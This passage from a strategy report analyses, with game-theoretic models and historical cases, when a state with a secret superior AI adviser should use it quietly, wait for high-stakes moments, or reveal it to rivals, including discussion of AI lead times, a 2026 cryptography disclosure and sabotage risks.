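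In each round of Wang's model, the informed player can either guess the opponent's action correctly, which is worth 1, or miss on purpose, which is worth 0. The opponent believes that the player is guessing with some unknown rate of success. It starts from a Beta prior, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate, with two parameters *α* and *β* that act like successes and failures it has already seen. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate of the rate is

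(*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *s* + *f*).

If the estimate rises above a threshold *c*, the opponent quits for good.

If *α* = 1, *β* = 3 and *c* = 1/4, the opponent's first estimate is 1/4, which equals the threshold, so a success in the first round would raise it to 2/5 and end the game. After three failures the estimate is 1/7, and a success then brings it back to 1/4. The informed player can therefore succeed once for every three deliberate failures without ending the game.

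Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the player's discount factor *δ*, the value today of a point earned one round later. Succeeding at once earns 1 and ends the game. Failing for three rounds and then succeeding twice, which also ends the game, earns *δ*³ + *δ*⁴. Waiting is better only if *δ*³ + *δ*⁴ > 1, which requires *δ* to be above about 0.82. A player more patient than that should repeat the cycle of three failures and a success indefinitely, so that the game never ends. With *δ* = 0.9, this is worth about 2.1 points, roughly twice as much as a single immediate success but only about a fifth of the 10 points the player could earn by succeeding every time against an opponent who never quit.

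The discount factor can also represent the risk of losing the advantage for an unrelated reason, such as a defector or a breakthrough by the rival's own developers. If this risk were the only reason to value the future less, waiting would be better in this example only if the risk were below about 18 per cent a round.

Restraint is less attractive against a more suspicious opponent. The player should keep the game going forever if its discount factor is above about 0.62 when the opponent quits above 1/2, 0.82 when it quits above 1/4, and 0.93 when it quits above 1/10. Against a very wary opponent, the player has to fail so many times for each success that it may as well take one success and lose the secret.

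Wang also found an intermediate case. Suppose the opponent still quits when its estimate exceeds 1/4 but starts with *β* = 5, which makes its first estimate 1/6. After one failure, the player can succeed once without making the opponent quit, but a second success ends the game. A player with *δ* between about 0.62 and 0.82 should fail once and then succeed twice. It is patient enough to wait one round for an extra success, but not three.

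In all these cases the player should succeed whenever it can do so without crossing the threshold, since holding back any further gains nothing. This rule assumes that every success is worth the same, which Wang notes would not be true in real life. When the stakes vary, the player should fail in small matters and save its successes for large ones, a problem that Axelrod's earlier model addresses directly. If every fourth round were worth 10 points and the others 1, a player who succeeded only in every fourth round would deliberately fail three-quarters of the time but still collect 10 of every 13 points.

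The model's main weakness is its opponent, which Wang admits is "mechanical". It counts successes but doesn't take into account whether the failures are deliberate. A real rival would probably notice that its neighbour always lost three disputes and then won one. Wang suggests that the rival might not care, because a player who succeeds only a quarter of the time does it little harm, whether or not that player is informed. This is reasonable, but the model can't test it because it gives the opponent no payoffs. Wang tried to add a thinking opponent by extending Lee's experiment to an indefinite number of rounds, but had not derived any meaningful results.

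How much a player can gain by deceiving an opponent varies greatly between games. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who respond only to how often a player has made each move. It compares the player to a pool shark, who loses on purpose until someone agrees to play for money. In one of the paper's games, a player who announces a strategy and sticks to it earns nothing, while one who exploits the opponent's counting earns a point in roughly every second round. In another, the opponent has one move that is best whatever the player does, so the player gains nothing by deception. A rival that changed its ciphers and negotiators on a fixed schedule would be in a similar position to that opponent, because a holder of superior advice could not influence those precautions by losing on purpose.

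### Choosing the moment to reveal

In Wang's model the opponent grows suspicious over many rounds, but in other contests a single distinctive move reveals the player's advantage, and the player has to decide when to make it. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, studied this decision in contests that run continuously, such as a chase. They found that play divides into two phases. In the first, the informed player behaves the same way whichever type it is, so it gives up what its own type does best. In the second, which begins at a moment the player chooses, it uses its strength openly and the opponent immediately learns its type.

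Their example is a pursuit lasting 10 units of time. The evader is 50% stronger in one direction than in the other, and the pursuer doesn't know which. The pursuer is much more effective at the start and the evader at the end, with the change centred on time 5. In all four versions they calculated, the evader did best by hiding its stronger direction for part of the chase and then revealing it. The more sudden the change, the closer the best time to reveal it was to time 5.

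This is because the evader can do little with its special strength early on, when a pursuer who knew about it would be most dangerous. Later, the evader can use the strength fully and the pursuer is less able to respond. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026), attackers similarly hide their top speed by moving slowly. At a certain point they must speed up, or the defender could return to a better strategy and undo the deception's gains.

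This suggests that a holder should save the adviser's most distinctive recommendations for when the rival can no longer respond effectively. But Milzman and Maity's evader commits to a plan before it learns its own type, and once it knows, it may prefer to break the plan. They leave this difficulty for later work. A government that has resolved to wait may likewise change its mind when its adviser offers it a tempting success.

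### More than one rival

Most states deal with several rivals at once, and each rival can watch how the others fare. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) gives an example in which the United States might want to hide the exact size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position. If Russia can see how the United States bargains with Iran, it may learn about the size of the arsenal.

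Pahl combined the two examples that Renault worked through. The informed player plays the gas dispute against one opponent and the game in the table against another. The same secret determines the payoffs in both, and everyone sees all the moves. The player would earn 1 a round against the second opponent alone by revealing part of the secret, and 1/4 a round against the first alone by revealing nothing. But if it signals to the second opponent, the first sees the signal too and moves to a belief of 1/4 or 3/4. The gas dispute is then worth only 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 a round, and the total falls from 1.25 to about 1.19.

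In this case the informed player can avoid the loss, but only if the second opponent cooperates. The player always chooses Top while the opponent alternates between Right and Middle. The player then earns an average of 1 in either game (2 and 0 in game A, −2 and 4 in game B), and its moves reveal nothing. Each side keeps to the pattern because the other would punish any departure. Pahl proved that this kind of arrangement recovers the full amount whenever both games have an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals nothing.

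With some combinations of games, the informed player cannot keep its full earnings from both. In another of Pahl's examples, the first opponent can do nothing to stop the player from earning 1 a round by using its secret openly. The second opponent plays the gas dispute, which is worth 1/4 a round as long as the secret is safe. The two games are worth 1.25 separately but only 1 together, because the player does best to use the secret fully against the first opponent and give up its earnings from the second.

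Commanders using Ultra faced a similar conflict between theatres of war. If an adviser helped its holder with trade, border disputes and military planning, the holder would have to consider all three when deciding how freely to use it in any one. The holder might sensibly use the adviser most where rivals in the other areas could not see the results.

### How well the theory fits an adviser

In Aumann and Maschler's games the secret is one fact that never changes, but an adviser produces new advice for every problem, and outdated advice is no longer worth hiding. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) studies a version of the gas dispute in which the gas can change sides between rounds. If it is equally likely to stay or move, what the opponent learned in the last round is useless, so the informed player can use its knowledge fully and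 earn 1/2 every round. If the gas stays put with probability 2/3, the value falls to 0.4. If it never moves, the value is 1/4, as before.

This suggests that a holder can act fairly freely on advice that applies to only one dispute. A rival that sees the best opening offer in a gas negotiation probably learns little about the best one in talks over an old debt. But in Bressaud and Quas's game, the opponent knows from the start that the other player is informed. A rival that did not know could work it out from a long series of good decisions, even if each piece of advice was useless by the time the rival understood it. The adviser's existence is a much longer-lasting secret than anything it recommends, so the holder needs restraint mainly where its conduct would reveal the adviser.

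Even that secret changes over time, because developers improve AI systems and rivals acquire better ones. With a fixed secret, the informed player eventually stops revealing information. In *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), where the secret changes, the player reveals information whenever the opponent's belief is in certain ranges and reveals nothing otherwise. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013), which also studies changing secrets, includes a case in which a player who always takes the best payoff available reveals information and later regrets it.

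The assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss is harder to defend. The neighbour in the opening example lost three negotiations, but it still got a gas contract, a settled boundary and some of its money back, and it may have preferred all of these to no agreement. When both sides can gain, secrecy may be worth much less. Renault cites a result by Jonathan Shalev for repeated games in which the opponent's payoffs don't depend on the secret. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same payoffs as one in which the informed player reveals everything. The condition could well hold for a fishing boundary, which is worth the same to the neighbour whoever advised the other side.

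Shalev's result concerns what the players could achieve, and they might settle on something worse, so it does not guarantee that every holder could safely reveal its adviser. Sorin notes that in some games both players would gain from cooperating but cannot do so in equilibrium, because one of them lacks information and neither can trust the other not to cheat. A neighbour that had just discovered that a state used a secret adviser to beat it in three negotiations might well be unwilling to trust that state.

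## The case for using the advantage at once

In most of these games, the informed player keeps its advantage for as long as it hides what it knows, but a holder can't, because its rivals' developers keep improving their own AI whether or not they suspect anything. A government that saves its adviser for a great crisis may find, two years later, that its neighbour has one just as good. It will also have accepted worse terms in every negotiation in between, which it can't redo. If a lead is going to expire anyway, there is a good case for using it early.

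### Axelrod's question

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a state should risk a means of surprising its opponents and when to save it for a more important occasion. He treated double agents, broken codes, spies and new weapons as versions of the same problem, because a state can seldom use any of them without risking exposure.

Axelrod illustrated the problem using a dice game in which the player can wait for a high roll but has to pay to stay in. Taking the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better earns $8.25, the most the player can expect. Holding out for a six loses $3 because waiting costs more than the prize. The best plan in such a game is to set a minimum and act as soon as the stakes reach it. Someone who wants to hoard a secret has to show that the minimum should be high, and the right minimum depends on how quickly the secret would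 lose its value unused.

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks on computer systems through flaws that the owners don't know about. It applies to an advisory AI only by analogy. The model uses four quantities:

- *Stealth*, *S*, is the probability that the secret survives to the next period if the holder uses it now.
- *Persistence*, *P*, is the probability that it survives to the next period if the holder does not use it now.
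- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which the holder will use it.
- The discount factor, *w*, is the value today of a point gained one period later.

The holder knows today's stakes, *s*, but only the odds of future ones. Let *G*(*T*) be the average stakes on the occasions when it acts, and *V* the value of having the secret. If the holder acts, it gains the stakes and keeps a secret worth *wSV* on average. If it waits, it gains nothing today and keeps a secret worth *wPV*. Weighting these by how often each happens gives

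*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] *wPV*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)].

The holder should choose the threshold that maximizes *V*. By the same reasoning, it should act on any single occasion if *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, which is the future value that acting puts at risk. This value depends on the gap between Persistence and Stealth, so a holder risks little by using a secret that it would probably have lost anyway.

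### Two secrets compared

Suppose the stakes in each period are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and *w* is 0.9. The table shows the value of two secrets under each threshold. One is durable but easy to expose, with *P* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.2. The other is short-lived but hard to see, with *P* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.4.

| Use the secret when stakes are at least | Durable, easily exposed | Short-lived, hard to see |
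|---|---|---|
| 1 (every time) | 4.27 | **5.47** |
| 2 | 4.71 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 5.04 | 4.92 |
| 4 | **5.18** | 4.20 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.77 |

The holder of the durable secret should wait for stakes of 4 or more, which makes the secret worth about 5.2. The holder of the short-lived secret should use it every time, which makes it worth about 5.5. Waiting for stakes of 4 or more would reduce that value by nearly a quarter. Even the durable secret is worth less if its holder waits for stakes of 6 than if they use it every time.

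The short-lived secret is this report's own illustration of an advisory AI. It assumes that rivals will probably catch up soon and that a single piece of good advice seldom reveals the AI. Nobody has measured either probability for a real advisory AI.

In Axelrod and Iliev's calculations, Stealth and Persistence have opposite effects on the best threshold. With Persistence fixed at 0.8, the threshold falls from 3 to 1 as Stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8. When they instead set Stealth at half of Persistence, the threshold rises from 1 for the least durable secrets to 4 for a secret that would last forever if unused.

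They also applied the model to real events, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, so it would probably not have stayed usable for long. It was also well hidden, since it varied the centrifuges' speed while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. Delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. Under the model, the best choice was therefore to use Stuxnet as soon as possible, which the attackers apparently did.

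In Axelrod and Iliev's view, China used a durable advantage too soon in 2010. It supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. When Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China abruptly stopped exporting them. It never admitted a political motive, although the timing left little doubt that it had one. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. If China had waited, it might have kept its power over its customers for years and could have used it in a more important dispute.

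These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the probabilities after the event, without access to the attackers' own estimates. They also cite evidence that outsiders rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two popular web browsers over three years, so some software flaws last much longer than they assumed Stuxnet's would.

### How advice differs from a broken code

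The model treats a secret as either usable or lost. This is roughly right for a broken code, since the enemy can change its cipher overnight. Computer attacks can be similar. *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating computer attack and defence, assumes that a defender learns everything about a hidden flaw as soon as the attacker exploits it. China's hold over its customers also depended on a weakness they could remove.

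An AI adviser that improves its holder's decisions doesn't depend on any one weakness in the rival. If the neighbour in the opening example discovered the AI, the AI could still work out what the neighbour wanted from the next gas contract and which concessions would harm the holder least. The neighbour could bring in a mediator or reveal less about its position, but the AI could account for those changes too. Exposure would mainly reduce the holder's lead time, because a rival that knows about the AI will probably try harder to catch up.

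The model can allow for this by replacing *S* in the formula with *S* + *r*(*P* − *S*), where *r* is the share of the adviser's value that survives exposure. For the durable secret in the table, the best threshold falls from 4 to 3 if the holder keeps half the value after exposure, and to 2 if it keeps four-fifths. So the difference between advice and a code weakens the case for waiting, but doesn't eliminate it when the lead would otherwise last for years.

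The share of the advantage that survives once rivals learn about the AI could also be small. A rival that stole a working copy of the adviser would end the lead at once. Some advice works only because the other side doesn't expect it, and a rival that knew about the AI might distrust every generous offer. Advice on bluffing would probably lose more value than advice on finding a deal that both sides prefer.

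### How long a lead in AI lasts

The best public evidence on how fast leads shrink comes from comparing the leading commercial models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a commercial model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

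Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. The lag seems to be longer in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity matched the commercial leaders of six to seven months earlier.

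Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A state choosing when to use its adviser would have more reason to trust the private tests, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

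These figures compare models that the public can use, so they don't directly estimate Persistence for a secret adviser. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a holder with an unreleased model would have that head start as well. But a rival that can buy access to the leading commercial models doesn't have to wait for open-weight ones. There is also no accepted test of statecraft, and a foreign ministry may take years to learn to use a model that its country's developers already have.

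If the risk of losing a lead is the same every day, a lead that lasts four months on average has only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a year. The illustration's Persistence of 0.5 a year implies an average lead of about 17 months. That includes a private head start of about a year on top of the four-month public lag, which seems generous. With a shorter lead, the case for using the adviser at once would be stronger.

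Competition should shorten leads further. Axelrod and Iliev made this argument about the market for unknown software flaws. When more people search for them, someone else is more likely to find any particular one, so its owner should use it sooner and for smaller gains. Wang suggests extending the model of deliberate failure to a case in which several players know the same secret. They would all do better if everyone held back, but each would do best by acting while the others waited. Two states with secret advisers could be in this position, since the one that acted first might put every other government on its guard.

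A holder that keeps improving its adviser has less reason to hurry. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep moving ahead. A state whose rivals matched each of its models within months could still stay ahead for years, as long as it always had a better one by then. Its overall lead would then be a durable secret, even though no single model was. If exposure led a rival to start an emergency programme, the holder could lose its lead with later models as well.

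### How often the chance to act comes

The case for using a short-lived secret every time rests on the assumption that each period brings one occasion to use it. In a footnote, Axelrod credits William R. Harris with the point that a secret may lose its value at a steady rate per year, however many events occur. In wartime, another important event soon follows, so the holder loses little by waiting. In a long peace with few events, the holder has more reason to act now, for example by misleading a rival into investing in the wrong defences.

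An adviser on diplomacy and trade might have plenty to do in peacetime. Suppose the short-lived secret still has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a year unused, and a year's delay still means a 10 per cent loss, but the holder now has ten occasions a year to use it. Suppose also that each use still cuts the secret's chance of surviving to the next occasion by a fifth. The best threshold rises from 1 to 3. The holder can be choosier because a better occasion will probably come along before the lead runs out, but it should still act on two-thirds of its occasions.

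### Rare crises and dramatic moves

A stronger reason to wait is that a few events in international politics matter far more than all the others. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing stakes of 1 to 6 with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, still equally likely. With one occasion per period, the holder of the durable secret should now wait for stakes of 16 or more. That makes the secret worth 21.6, compared with 12.8 if the holder uses it every time. The holder of the short-lived secret should pass up only stakes of 1, and gains less than 1 per cent by doing so.

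The rival may also be easier to surprise in a crisis. Axelrod thought leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. If they have only seen an opponent behave predictably in small disputes, they may not realise it was saving its means of surprise for a large one.

But the model assumes that the holder's earlier choices don't affect the stakes it faces later. Using the adviser to settle a border dispute this year might prevent the war that a more cautious government would have saved it for. Early gains can also continue for years, as they do with a good gas contract. Both possibilities favour earlier use, as does the risk that an adviser with no record in small matters will fail in its first crisis, or that leaders will be too nervous to follow it.

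Stealth also depends on what the holder does with the advice. A surprise landing or an astonishing reversal of alliances invites an investigation, while slightly better terms in an ordinary trade negotiation probably don't. Suppose a durable adviser has Persistence of 0.95, and Stealth of 0.9 when its advice is spread over many small decisions. If stakes again range from 1 to 6, the holder should use the advice every time, which makes the adviser worth about 18.4. If a dramatic move had Stealth of only 0.2, the holder should make it only for stakes above about 12, more than twice the highest on the scale.

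An adviser whose lead is about to end has little future value left to protect. For the short-lived adviser in the table, a dramatic move with Stealth of only 0.1 would therefore be worth making for stakes of 2 or more. To judge whether its lead is about to end, the holder needs a good estimate of how close its rivals are, and they may be hiding their progress too.

The model probably makes quiet use look safer than it is. In it, each use is equally likely to expose the secret, no matter how many came before, whereas in Wang's model suspicion grows with each success.

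## The case for letting rivals see it

A state that keeps its adviser secret may win better terms from its rivals, but it can't frighten them with an adviser they don't know about. The neighbour in the opening example has no reason to avoid a fourth dispute or to give way early in one. Some strategists argue that a state with a secret advantage should sometimes let its rivals see part of it.

### What a hidden capability cannot do

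In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but keeps it secret until an attack is under way, so it deters nobody. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a problem with what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it. But if North Korea understood the cyber and electronic methods that the United States has allegedly used against its missiles, it could fix the flaws those methods exploit.

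The owner of such a capability can keep it secret, but then it won't deter anyone. The owner can announce the capability without proving it, but a rival may assume the claim is a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing but might help the rival develop a countermeasure.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, thought that states in long peacetime rivalries have more reason to reveal clandestine capabilities than most earlier writers had concluded. They argued that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if it is uncertain whether the rival could counter it. Duplication here seems to refer to the owner's ability to replace the capability or do the same job another way, rather than the rival's ability to copy it. An owner who could do this would lose little if the rival found a countermeasure.

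Two episodes from the 1980s illustrate these conditions. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it gave them a rare advantage and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, because the intercepts exposed Moscow's lies about the incident. The ability to intercept this low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and Green and Long thought the Soviet air defence forces would be slow to change their procedures.

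### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long tested their argument most fully on the American effort to find Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. These submarines mattered because the Soviets could use them to retaliate even after losing their land-based missiles. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast.

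In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines. If Soviet leaders had known, they might have been more cautious in a crisis, but American leaders kept the ability secret because they feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed it, and the Soviets did make their submarines quieter. The United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

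As the technology changed, American officials had to reconsider from time to time what to hide and what to show. Longer-range missiles let the Soviets keep their submarines in "bastions", areas near home where aircraft and surface ships protected them. By the mid-1980s American officials often said that Moscow expected Western forces to attack its missile submarines in a war, and their own public statements may have encouraged that expectation.

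According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, the history of this contest confirms the two predictions. But this is only one rivalry, and the people who proposed the theory chose it. The 1960s are a warning to holders that they may lose a secret to spies without having used it to deter anyone.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state may be able to reveal what a capability does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect by radar, but misled them about the technology. French intelligence had obtained a set of documents, the Farewell Dossier, that revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The Americans allegedly used the dossier to work out which false information the Soviets would believe. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat,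 but found no evidence that they had a system to counter it.

Green and Long think this partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the account of the deception relies partly on one of the people who planned it. The Soviets may also have lacked a countermeasure simply because stealth was hard to counter.

Holmes, a naval strategist, recommends the same approach more generally. A navy could convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. This would suit the holder of a superior AI adviser, who could admit to having one without revealing how its developers trained it.

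Making rivals believe the claim would be harder. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because their missiles and guns were on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because their far better technology was inside their hulls. An adviser has even less to show, and any government can announce that it has one. A government that does have one could give a neutral country sealed forecasts of international events, to be opened a year later, so that rivals could compare them with their own analysts' forecasts. That would be fairly convincing evidence that the adviser was good at forecasting, but not that it was good at bargaining. Rivals would also learn which of their own decisions the government had foreseen.

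Secrecy also causes problems inside a government. Green and Long describe classified war games in which the organisers told participants only to trust that certain secret capabilities would work. One American wargamer called these "magic pixie dust". Officials can't plan around an AI adviser they don't know about, and if only a president and three aides may consult it, the people who carry out its advice may not understand what they are meant to achieve.

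### Revealing in order to provoke

Deterrence is one reason to reveal a capability, but a state may also want its rival to react. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, distinguishes concealing a capability, which delays a rival's response, from revealing it, which can provoke a response that helps the state revealing it. For example, according to an article in War on the Rocks, American investment in bombers during the Cold War exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. A state can also reveal a technology it has abandoned, hoping its rival will waste money on it, or reveal a capability that is becoming obsolete to get some last value from it.

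Mahnken also argues that openness can prevent a war that would hurt both sides, a benefit that doesn't depend on manipulating the rival. A rival that doesn't know about a state's hidden capabilities will misjudge the balance of power, and may be confident enough to start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Mahnken suggests that leaders consider how important the rival thinks the capability is, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it could counter the capability and how much effort that would take, and how soon they themselves could take the next step. The last criterion may matter most to a holder. A government that already has a better AI model in reserve could reveal the old one just before rivals catch up. At that point, according to the timing model in the previous section, it also has little reason to protect the secret.

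But a disclosure could easily provoke the wrong response. The Soviets could spend heavily on air defence without building anything that endangered the United States, but a rival that reacts to a superior adviser will probably spend on AI. Mahnken also warns that the United States understands China and Russia less well than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War, which makes their reactions harder to predict.

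### How well an adviser meets the two conditions

Green and Long's first condition favours secrecy for a holder with only one good system. That system is by definition better than any human strategist, so the holder would have no equal substitute if a rival sabotaged it or found a way to blunt its advice. The condition favours disclosure when the holder's developers produce a better model every few months, because the holder could soon replace whatever it lost.

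The second condition mostly favours disclosure, because an adviser, unlike a broken code, doesn't depend on a flaw that the rival can fix. The main dangers are that the rival will steal the adviser or build one as good. The added risk from disclosure depends on how much more effort the rival would put into either if it knew about the adviser. A rival that is already spending all it can on AI and trying to steal every leading model might change little, while one that has neglected AI might start an emergency programme.

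In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. This objection applies with some force to an AI adviser, because news that such a system is possible would encourage developers in every state, including states the holder had no wish to deter. Green and Long's framework offers a partial answer, since a state can reveal an effect without the method, as the Americans did with stealth. But hiding the method protects an adviser less well than an aircraft if a rival is held back mainly by doubt that anyone can build such an adviser.

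An adviser can also do more for its holder while secret than most clandestine capabilities can. The ability to track submarines would have been most useful in a war, so in peacetime the United States had to reveal it to gain much political influence from it. An adviser can improve the holder's results in every negotiation without the other side knowing it exists. It can therefore win concessions while hidden, though not those a rival makes out of fear. By disclosing it, the holder would give up some of these gains for a deterrent effect that nobody has measured. That would probably be worthwhile only if the holder faced a serious risk of attack and had reason to think its rival was overconfident.

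### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A recent case shows what can happen when the owners of a new AI capability reveal that it exists but hide the details. It is only an analogy for a state's adviser, because it concerns codebreaking by commercial laboratories. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told US officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

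Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto (2026) noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA didn't specify the systems or the discoveries. Three days after the announcement, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

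Under Green and Long's conditions, a government that wanted to exploit these weaknesses should have kept quiet, because rivals can protect themselves by adopting newer encryption standards that don't have them. But American companies and agencies also use the vulnerable systems, and the government couldn't warn them without warning everyone. China's state broadcaster covered the story within two days in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (CGTN, 2026). A holder has no similar duty to disclose its adviser, since secrecy about it doesn't leave the holder's own citizens exposed.

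The announcements still gave rivals useful information. Rivals now know that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and that the newer standards are unaffected, which narrows the search. They also know that two laboratories succeeded separately, so a third might too. VandeHei reports that some US intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, but Chinese developers may not need to. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that, on 30 November, researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. These findings concern different technologies, so they don't prove that Chinese models could repeat the American discoveries, but they suggest that hiding the method may not protect a lead for long.

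Saying so little also caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. If a government admitted to having a superior adviser but wouldn't say how good it was, rivals would have to guess. A high guess might deter them, but it might also frighten them into attacking the system.

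### Sabotage and war

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. A state might begin by spying on the project, then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with its models, and then launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems of its data centres. If these efforts failed, it might bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during that time.

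In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about war. Calls for a race assume that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it is finished. Security that kept out spies would stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing the work, but it would also give them more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to build transformative AI, in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

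Both works concern systems that could overturn the military balance, whereas a better gas contract would not. But a government that learned its neighbour had an AI better than any human strategist might not see the difference. It might reasonably ask what else the AI's developers could build, and whether the AI was already helping to plan a war.

China's public response to powerful American models has been milder than these arguments might suggest. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of its Ministry of State Security, described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. This is weak evidence that rivals tolerate an AI lead they can see, because a government that had responded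 with sabotage would be unlikely to admit it.

### Secrecy or limits

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, object to the pursuit of dominance, and neither group recommends hiding it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "rumors alone can spark fears". They want states to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a data centre was creating dangerous new models. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a superintelligence project, since rivals can monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. They propose that states agree not to build superintelligence and verify that everyone complies.

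Their case for such an agreement rests on a simple game. If two states both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back if *q* is greater than 1/9.

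A state needs very little trust to cooperate in this game, but only because the payoff for mutual restraint is so high. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be greater than 1/2. If restraint meant giving up an AI adviser, the payoff might be lower still, because the state would lose real benefits to avoid a fairly small risk of war.

Limits on an adviser would also be harder to verify than limits on a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell such a project from civilian AI, but a government could run an adviser in the same data centres as its tax software. Inspectors would have little chance of proving that no minister had consulted it, though they might be able to check that the holder wasn't training a much stronger model. A holder that wanted to reassure its rivals could therefore admit to having the adviser, open its largest data centres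 to inspection and keep the advice private.

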